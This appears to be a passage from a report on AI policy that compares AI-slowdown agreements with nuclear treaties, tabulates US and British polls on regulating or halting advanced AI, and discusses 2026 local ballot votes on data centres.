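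Nuclear treaties also lasted only while their members wanted them. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty has since expired. Even verification good enough to show a government that its rival is complying can't make either government want a treaty.

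### Regulate, slow or stop

Public pressure could change what governments want. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Polls suggest it has a large potential audience, but responses depend a good deal on the question asked.

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, asked Americans about AI rules. YouGov polled Britons for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute polled Americans. The Pew Research Center published a survey of the American public and AI experts that it had conducted in 2024. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about the speed of progress.

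| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts | Whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | Not far enough: 58% of the public, 56% of experts |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | Keep rules 80%, develop quickly 9% |
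| AI Impacts | 2,778 AI researchers | Which speed of progress over five years would make them most optimistic for humanity | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 38% |
| YouGov | 2,344 British adults | A law making developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87% in favour |
| YouGov | The same people | A law against developing AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | Not until proven safe and controllable, or never: 64%. As quickly as possible: 5% |

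The YouGov poll gives the clearest comparison, because the same people answered both questions. Support was 27 percentage points lower for a ban than for proof of safety, but a majority still favoured the ban. The Gallup result shows that most Americans would accept slower progress in exchange for rules, which is different from wanting slower progress for its own sake. The Future of Life Institute's figure combines people who want superhuman AI once it is safe with people who never want it, so it can't show how many would support a permanent ban.

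Experts and the public gave almost the same answer about regulation, but the researchers were divided on speed, with slightly more wanting faster progress than slower. All these surveys predate the Hugging Face attack, and opinions may have changed since. No respondents were asked to weigh a halt against a specific loss, such as a new medicine or a lead over China. Finke notes that little data exists from most countries beyond the United States and Britain. A halt would need China's agreement, and these polls don't measure what people there would accept.

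Americans have also voted on data centres, an issue close to AI. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on them in ten states on 3 November 2026. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of these votes. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The results are weak evidence of how voters see AI safety, because opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B. Someone who votes against a data centre to protect the local water supply may not mind if the same company trains the same model elsewhere. The results also don't represent the country, because the measures appeared where residents cared enough to put them on the ballot. The measures could still slow AI a little by making data centres harder to build.
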